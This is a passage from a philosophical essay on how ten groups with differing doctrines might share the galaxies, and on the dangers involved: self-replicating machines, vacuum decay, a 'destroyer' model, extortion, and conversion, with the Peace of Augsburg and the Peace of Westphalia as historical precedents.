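Machines that copy themselves are less speculative than vacuum decay, since bacteria already do something similar. A small share of resources would be enough to launch them, because they would build the rest from material in the victim's galaxy. If one machine and all its copies each made another copy once a decade, there would be more than 100 billion after 370 years, about one for every star in a large galaxy. Travel between stars would slow this growth a great deal, but the machines would need no further help from the people who sent them.

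Wiblin describes such machines as an attacker's best long-term hope. Once established inside a galaxy, they could attack at short range, where the defender has less of an advantage. But the defender could find and destroy them while they were still few, provided a monitoring system covered the whole galaxy and kept working under bombardment.

Good defences make self-replicating machines much less dangerous, but no defence would stop vacuum decay once it had started. Empty galaxies and careless owners would be the most exposed to the machines. A single failure could endanger everyone else, because machines that took over one galaxy could use its resources to attack the next.

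### The destroyer model

If one person could destroy everything, the number of people with the means to do so would matter a great deal. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* presents a simple model of this problem. It divides "powerholders", the people who control the future, into four types:

- Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with diverse societies of flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct goal.
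- Rivals want the same distant galaxies for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping them untouched.
- Easygoers want a good life near home and care little about distant galaxies.
- Destroyers want something that would ruin the future for everyone, and will bring it about if they can.

If there are no destroyers, *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals divide the distant galaxies, and the future achieves *B*/(*R* + *B*) of its possible value. If there is even one destroyer, it achieves none of that value. Adding powerholders makes it more likely that at least one is a bodhisattva, but also that at least one is a destroyer.

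Forethought puts the share of destroyers between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, which it admits is a wild guess. If so, the best number of powerholders is about 10,000. Other benefits of diversity, such as bargains over goals that many people share, raise the recommended number to between 10,000 and a million, and the author suspects the true figure is higher still.

If a fraction *d* of people are destroyers and *N* people hold power, the chance that no one in power is a destroyer is (1 − *d*)ᴺ. The last row of the table averages this chance over the whole guessed range, treating each power of ten as equally likely.

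| Rate of destroyers | 10,000 powerholders | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One in 10,000** | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| **One in a million** | 99% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| **One in 100 million** | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| **Average over the range** | 91% | 44% | 2% |

For the ten groups, the risk depends on who controls the dangerous machinery. If only their ten governing bodies do, the chance that none is a destroyer is about 99.9%, even at the highest rate. But if each of ten billion people had a personal share large enough to cause a disaster, about 100 of them would be destroyers even at the lowest rate. Personal shares looked fairer than giving everything to each doctrine's leaders, but they would be far more dangerous if one share were enough to end everything.

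A destroyer might belong to any of the ten groups. The tenth doctrine's holders want to rule unbelievers, so they have a reason to keep them alive. A gentle person who believed that suffering in other galaxies outweighed the happiness there might have a stronger reason to end all life. Someone else might take a fatal risk out of curiosity, or threaten disaster to win concessions and then have to carry it out.

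The model counts each powerholder only once, so it leaves out the risk that builds up over time. If the whole population has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster each century, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% over a million years and 63% over 100 million years. These figures assume that the risk per century never falls. It would fall if people found better ways to prevent such disasters, or if the groups moved permanently out of one another's reach.

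Forethought thinks a single bad actor is rather unlikely to be able to destroy so much, so it gives this danger less weight than the benefits of diversity. Such destruction is most likely if powerholders have spread across space and a destroyer works in secret until it is too late. But the other powerholders would probably foresee this danger, and they could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment not to cause such destruction.

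### Commitments before departure

Such a commitment would be worth little if it were only a promise. MacAskill describes how two countries might make a treaty that lasts indefinitely. They would design all their police and military AI systems to follow the treaty, and each side would inspect the other's systems to confirm that they do. This would require understanding the inner workings of AI systems much better than people do today. The ten groups could similarly fit every departing ship with AI systems that refused to build certain machines.

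All ten groups would have a reason to accept a ban on causing vacuum decay. The tenth group's members might resent limits on their fleets, since the other nine could use those limits to keep them weak, but vacuum decay would destroy their own temples too. The ban would also bind the nine, so the tenth group could accept it without admitting that its doctrine was dangerous. Locust-like groups might also agree to the ban, because vacuum decay would destroy the resources they want to consume, though they would object to limits on expansion.

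The ban would have to work almost perfectly. If 100 destroyers each made one attempt, the guards would have to stop all but about one in 10,000 attempts to keep the chance of disaster near 1%.

How difficult this is to police depends on the equipment it requires. If it takes an accelerator as wide as the Sun, a few observers in each galaxy might be enough, because the accelerator would be easy to notice and slow to build. If an artificial black hole in a small laboratory would do, guards would have to watch every laboratory in every share, and a system that can do that can also watch every school and place of worship.

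### The cost of central control

Carlsmith finds this kind of control frightening, though he thinks some of it may be necessary. Preventing dangerous competition could mean limiting space settlement, population growth, technology and armed forces, or forbidding people to create beings with certain values. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

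People who support central control usually imagine the version they would like best, and Carlsmith warns that they may get a much worse one. The authority might become totalitarian, be incompetent, or behave like an old guild that keeps out newcomers and stops anyone from learning or experimenting. It would also have to prevent conflict among its own members and foresee changes over very long periods, and it might fail at either.

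Limited powers can also grow. MacAskill points out that a government with ten secure years in power can use them to secure the next 20, and then another 40. He adds that a world that at first commits itself only to minimal moral norms might gradually lock in much more. The ten groups might create guards to prevent vacuum decay and find, a thousand years later, that the guards had begun to decide which doctrines were likely to produce destroyers. An intolerant group that gained control of the guards would no longer need a fleet, because they would already be inside every share.

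Suppose there is a 10% chance that vacuum decay is possible and that somebody would eventually cause it if nobody intervened. If decay and permanent tyranny are equally bad, a system of guards that always prevented decay would be worth having as long as its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny was below 10%. If people learned that nobody could cause decay, the guards would still create a risk of tyranny without reducing the risk of decay.

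The ten groups therefore have good reason to settle the physics before they divide the galaxies. The experts Stone and colleagues surveyed most often recommended developing theories beyond the Standard Model, and some wanted more precise measurements of the Higgs boson. This research might take centuries, and some galaxies would pass out of reach in that time, but it wouldn't restrict anyone's religion or way of life.

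If the groups did need guards, they could reduce the risk of tyranny by limiting the guards to stopping a short list of machines, with no power over what people believe or how they govern themselves. Each group could inspect the guards in the other shares, and any change to the list could require the consent of all ten. The guards might then be unable to stop a danger that nobody had foreseen, but guards who could act against anything they considered dangerous would be much harder to control.

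### Which physical facts would make a small doctrine dangerous?

If the nine responded to these dangers by offering the tenth group one galaxy instead of 100, conquest would be much harder. If both sides made equal effort, the group could use only one galaxy's output against another's, so an attack would fail whenever defending a galaxy took fewer resources than capturing one. The group would be a danger only if attackers had the advantage or its neighbours had failed to prepare.

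The smaller share would help much less in a race for unclaimed galaxies. One star supplies enough energy to launch ships in every direction, so a tiny locust-like group could grow very large if it left early and nobody guarded the galaxies in its path. Self-replicating machines would pose the same danger wherever one small probe could land and multiply unnoticed.

Reducing the group's share would not protect against vacuum decay unless it left the group with too little energy or material to build the equipment to trigger it. If a single laboratory were enough, a group with one planet would be as dangerous as one with 100 galaxies, and so would any small group among the nine. Refusing a share only to the tenth group would leave nearly all of this danger in place. The nine would have to control the equipment everywhere, including in their own shares, or settle so far apart that nothing could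 ever travel between them.

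## Extortion and conversion across borders

Even if no fleet can cross a border, messages can, and people can use them to make demands or win converts. The defences that would protect the nine groups from conquest do little against either, and in one respect they make extortion easier.

### Alice's threat

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trade between people with different values will make the future much better, but think threats could undo this benefit. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Bob would have preferred a world without Alice whether he refuses and the animals suffer, or gives in and loses the resources.

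Ordinary trade leaves both sides better off. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about littering, he can start recycling in exchange for her not littering, and both will think the world has improved.

Suppose Alice leads the tenth group and Bob leads one of the nine. While they live under common institutions, the police can stop her from hurting the animals. After the division, she can keep them deep inside her own 100 galaxies. Bob would have to invade to rescue them, and if defence is dominant, he would fail. Alice can carry out her threat at home, without a fleet. She could also threaten to cause vacuum decay, but Bob would have more reason to doubt that threat because it would destroy her own share.

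MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly have in mind bargaining before people have spread widely through space, when groups would trade claims to galaxies that nobody has reached. This would avoid the delays of bargaining between galaxies, which could take millions of years. Alice could make her threat at that stage and program her ships to carry it out unless Bob signed. They expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, and the same technology could presumably make threats iron-clad too.

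Alice needs some commitment of this kind because hurting the animals gains her nothing once Bob has refused. Suppose she demands five galaxies, and the cruelty she threatens would be as bad for Bob as losing 100. If he thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she will do it, giving in looks better than refusing. But other groups may then make demands too. If Bob had committed to never giving in, and Alice knew this in advance, she would have no reason to threaten him. The worst case is that each commits without knowing that the other has, because the animals then suffer and nobody gains.

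### How a few galaxies could outweigh the rest

Suppose people carry out threats in ten of the 1,000 galaxies, making each as bad as it could be, and the other 990 are as good as they could be. Someone who gives good and bad things equal weight would value this future at 990 − 10 = 980, 2% below the maximum. Someone who thinks bad things matter 100 times as much would value it at 990 − 1,000 = −10, which is worse than nothing. In general, if bad things matter *w* times as much as good ones, the total becomes negative when executed threats take up more than 1/(1 + *w*) of all resources, or about 9% when *w* is 10.

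MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways a person could reach such a result. Some people think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Others might think that good things can add only so much value, while every further bad thing makes the world worse by the same amount. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could also be alarmed if suffering turned out to take far fewer resources to produce.

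Bob's side could lose heavily even if nobody carried out a threat. People with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could give up many galaxies under threat and gain none through threats of their own. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that threats may be quite hard to prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think preventing them is worth a substantial sacrifice, though they acknowledge not having studied the subject closely. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

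### Could a law forbid extortion?

Countries already have laws against extortion, blackmail and threats of violence, and courts can set aside contracts signed under duress. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that no legal system has drawn the line to exclude threats like Alice's. They suspect the line is very difficult to draw objectively.

Nozick's discussion of blackmail, earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, helps explain the difficulty. Suppose a man pays his neighbour not to put up a building that would spoil his view. If she really wanted the building, this is an ordinary bargain. If she invented the plan only to get paid for dropping it, he has bought only what he would have had if she had left him alone. Nozick thinks this gives the law a reason to forbid such exchanges, including blackmail. But a court would need to know whether she would have planned the building if nobody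 could pay her to drop it. Alice could say that she had always meant to farm animals for meat, and a judge in another galaxy would struggle to prove otherwise.

A law could avoid the question of motive by banning all cruelty in every share. The ten groups would then have to agree on what counts as cruelty, and somebody would have to enforce the ban in territory that is nearly impossible to invade. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. Groups that expected to gain from threats would have reason to reject it or leave it later.

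In 2018, the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed another idea, changing what threats target. Bob could come to care about something harmless, such as whether anyone makes metal spheres of a particular size, as much as he cares about the animals. If making the spheres took Alice fewer resources than harming the animals, she would threaten to make spheres instead, and nobody would suffer if she carried out the threat. But Bob could still lose galaxies to her, and he would have to care about the spheres sincerely enough for Alice to believe it.

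### Are intolerant doctrines more likely to extort?

A perfectly tolerant group could do what Alice does, since it would only have to want resources and not mind how animals are treated. The best argument that intolerant groups are more dangerous is in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about people who combine absolute certainty, hatred of outsiders and support for violence. Not everyone who holds an intolerant doctrine is a fanatic in this sense, but some holders of the tenth doctrine probably would be.

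The essay argues that fanatics' threats are more believable because fanatics have fewer moral constraints. People would take a threat of world war more seriously from a hateful fanatic than from a mild-mannered prime minister. The essay also reports a survey about punishment, with 1,084 usable responses from six countries. Depending on the country, 11% to 25% of respondents agreed that people should create a hell for the evil if none existed, and also said in other answers that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. People who wanted to create a hell also scored somewhat higher on measures of fanaticism. But the sample wasn't representative, many respondents contradicted themselves, and answers to such strange questions may not predict what anyone would do.

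None of this is direct evidence about extortion. The essay's historical cases are mostly wars and mass killings, and some of its points suggest that fanatics would be bad at extortion. An extortionist needs Bob to believe that the animals will be safe if he gives in. The essay argues that fanatics' promises are less credible than their threats, citing Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union despite their non-aggression pact. Someone who thinks that unbelievers deserve to suffer may hurt them even if his demands are met. And people who regard compromise as a betrayal of sacred values may refuse any deal that requires them to hold back.

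Readers of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the Effective Altruism Forum also questioned whether liberal states behave so differently. A sociologist from Indonesia pointed out that the United States supported the anti-communist massacres there in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely responsible, and that the United States had violated its own principles. Another reader warned liberals against excusing their own side's crimes as lapses while treating those of communists and theocrats as the natural result of their doctrines.

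Intolerant groups are plausibly somewhat more likely to extort, but the evidence is weak. A group's attitude to cruelty probably predicts extortion better than its intolerance does. If the tenth doctrine strictly forbade hurting animals, Alice would have trouble finding believers to carry out her threat. Its believers would also be unusually easy to extort, because they care what happens in every galaxy. One of the other nine groups could threaten to cover a few planets with blasphemous statues, which would take few resources and might horrify the tenth group as much as Alice's threat horrifies Bob.

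### Conversion as a transfer of control

For Rawls, people who try to persuade strangers to join their religion are exercising freedom of conscience and speech. Nozick's framework also allows missionary utopians, who try to persuade everyone to live in one kind of community but don't force them. But conversion can also transfer control of resources, including whole galaxies, from one doctrine to another.

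The number of galaxies a doctrine gains through conversion depends on who controls them. Suppose a billion people in a neighbouring share hold 100 galaxies, and 510 million of them convert to the tenth doctrine. If a majority governs the whole share, the tenth doctrine gains control of all 100 galaxies. If each person owns an equal portion, it gains 51. If a single ruler governs the share, missionaries need to convert only the ruler to gain all 100.

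MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that some ideas may spread because they are catchy rather than true. A few might be so powerful that most people who considered them would adopt them and then be unable to give them up. It would be odd to call this rational persuasion, although nobody would have used force. But the nine could hardly ban every idea that spreads quickly, since a good argument may also spread quickly.

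### The Peace of Augsburg

The Holy Roman Empire tried a division of this kind in 1555. After two wars between Catholics and Lutherans, King Ferdinand and the leading princes agreed at Augsburg that neither side would attack the other over religion. Retopea's *Augsburg 1555* explains that only princes and imperial cities had religious freedom. Their subjects had to follow the ruler's faith or leave. In 1586, according to *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, the law professor Joachim Stephan summed up the principle as *cuius regio, eius religio*, "whose the regime, his the religion".

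The treaty text in German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* contains several rules that the ten groups might want to copy or avoid:

- Rulers could not induce another ruler's subjects to change religion, or take those subjects under their protection.
- Dissenters could sell their property and emigrate with their families, after paying any taxes they owed and a reasonable sum for release from serfdom.
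- The peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans, leaving Calvinists and Anabaptists without protection.
- A Catholic archbishop, bishop or abbot who left the faith had to give up his office and its income.

The rule about bishops, known as the ecclesiastical reservation, mattered because many bishops also governed territories. The two sides could not agree on it, so Ferdinand imposed it on the emperor's authority. In 1582, Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg, the archbishop of Cologne, became a Calvinist and declared that Catholics and Calvinists would have equal standing in his lands. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the others were already Protestant, so keeping his office would have given Protestants a majority. Catholic forces, with Spanish help, drove him out in the war that followed, which lasted from 1583 to 1588.

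According to Christian History Institute's *Reasons of state*, the terms of the peace still largely held for 63 years. But Catholics resented Protestants for continuing to take over church property, and Protestants objected to Catholic efforts to win back princes and their subjects. Calvinism was also spreading, though it had no legal place in the settlement. By 1609 the two sides had formed rival military alliances. Distrust paralysed the courts, and the imperial diet, the assembly where princes and cities negotiated, stopped meeting after 1613.

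The Thirty Years' War began in May 1618, when Bohemian aristocrats threw three Habsburg officials out of a window in Prague Castle. *The 30 Years' War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague* (Peter Wilson, 2018) describes the war as a struggle over the Empire's political and religious balance, so conversions alone don't explain it, though they had helped make that balance unstable.

### The 1624 rule

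The negotiators who ended the war in 1648 made control depend much less on later changes of belief. Under the Treaty of Osnabrück, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces in part, whichever confession held church lands on 1 January 1624 would keep them. The rule about bishops who converted now applied to Protestants as well as Catholics, so neither side could gain a bishopric by converting its bishop.

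The date also protected ordinary people. Protestants in Catholic territories could keep practising their religion if they had done so in 1624, according to the Library of Congress's *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017). Under the Osnabrück treaty, subjects who adopted a different faith from their ruler's after the peace could worship privately at home, attend public services nearby and send their children to schools abroad. Their protection was incomplete, however, because another clause mentioned subjects whose lord ordered them to emigrate.

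The negotiators also stopped either side from using a majority in the diet to settle religious disputes. When Catholics and Protestants voted as separate blocs, only an agreement between them could decide the matter. Calvinists gained the same legal standing as Lutherans, but every other religion remained excluded. With these changes, the settlement governed religious coexistence in the Empire until 1803.

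The ten groups could adopt a similar rule by recording who controls each galaxy on the day of the division. If 510 million of Bob's people later converted, the tenth group would gain fellow believers but no territory. A strict version of this rule would be a form of value lock-in, because the converts would have to live under laws that most of them no longer believed in. A milder version would let them change their own laws but forbid them to hand their ships or weapons to the tenth group or to stop the remaining 490 million from leaving with their personal shares.

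The comparison has limits. Catholics and Lutherans shared an emperor, courts and a diet, and they described the 1555 peace as provisional until Christians reunited. Their territories lay close together, so a dissenter might walk to the next one, which would be impossible between galaxies. Most rulers on both sides were intolerant, unlike the nine groups. Sweden and France also fought in the war, but the ten groups would have no such outside powers around them unless they met aliens. Sixty-three years of partial success are weak evidence about a division meant to last for millions of years. Still, the history suggests that a settlement is fragile if it lets one person's conversion transfer a whole territory or gives a growing religion no legal place.

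### Which of these acts are aggression?

None of the main positions treats peaceful persuasion as aggression, though Popper would make an exception for incitement to persecution. None of them covers extortion between galaxies, so the last column of the table applies their principles to a new case.

| Position | Missionary persuasion | Converts take control of a share | Alice's threat |
|---|---|---|---|
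| **Rawls, *A Theory of Justice*** | A protected liberty | Allowed unless equal liberty is in danger | Unjust if the victims are people, but his theory doesn't cover animals |
| **Popper** | Allowed, but not incitement to persecution | Others may resist if the converts would end toleration | A serious threat of violence ends the duty to tolerate her |
| **Nozick** | Allowed | Allowed if dissenters can leave and nobody uses force | The central authority may forbid it as blackmail |
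| **Kukathas** | Allowed | Allowed if dissenters can leave | Puts pressure on Bob's conscience, but no authority has the task of stopping it |
| **Rawls, *The Law of Peoples*** | Allowed if it respects other peoples' independence | Their own affair unless they violate human rights or become aggressive | Not the conduct of a decent people, but force requires serious danger or grave abuses of human rights |

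Alice's threat against animals exposes a gap in Rawls's view. If she threatened to enslave people, other peoples could impose sanctions and, in an extreme case, intervene. But Rawls's list of human rights doesn't protect animals, so Bob could refuse to deal with her but would have no clear right to use force. The ten groups could close this gap by agreeing, before the division, to ban extreme cruelty to any creature that can suffer.

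Missionary work is harder to classify when a government organises it to take over a neighbour. Suppose the tenth group's leaders sent preachers to Bob's share with instructions to win a majority and then abolish elections. Each sermon might be lawful. Rawls would still have Bob's group wait until equal liberty was in danger, while Popper might let them act as soon as the preachers incited persecution. If converts could change only their own laws, and not other people's right to vote, Bob's group would have much less reason to restrict preaching.

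### What closing communication would cost

A sealed share that let no messages in or out would stop missionaries and prevent Alice from making new demands. It would not stop a threat she had made before the division, because her machines could carry it out without further messages. If they did, the animals would suffer even though Bob wouldn't know about it.

Closing communication would also prevent some useful trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect groups to gain from trading even when they have advanced technology, because they will want different places and materials, and some will be more patient or more willing to take risks. Groups could make many of these trades before they left. Since moving goods between galaxies may take more resources than making them at home, the main loss afterwards would be the chance to share knowledge. If one group discovered a new branch of mathematics or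 a safer way to run its machines, the others would have to rediscover it or do without.

The nine would also lose communication with the tenth share, which they might value more. Dissidents there couldn't reach them or learn that people elsewhere lived differently, and inspectors couldn't report that someone was building a dangerous machine. The nine would also shield their own mistakes from criticism, including any they had made about the tenth group.

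Nobody can stop light from crossing a border, so sealing a share would mean stopping the people inside from looking out. Anyone with a good enough telescope could pick up a sermon or a demand from another galaxy. To keep such messages out, the government of Bob's group would have to police its citizens' instruments and decide what they may hear, much as the tenth group's leaders might. Letting individuals choose their own filters and forbidding officials to give in to threats would be less intrusive, but some citizens would still listen to the missionaries, and some would convert.
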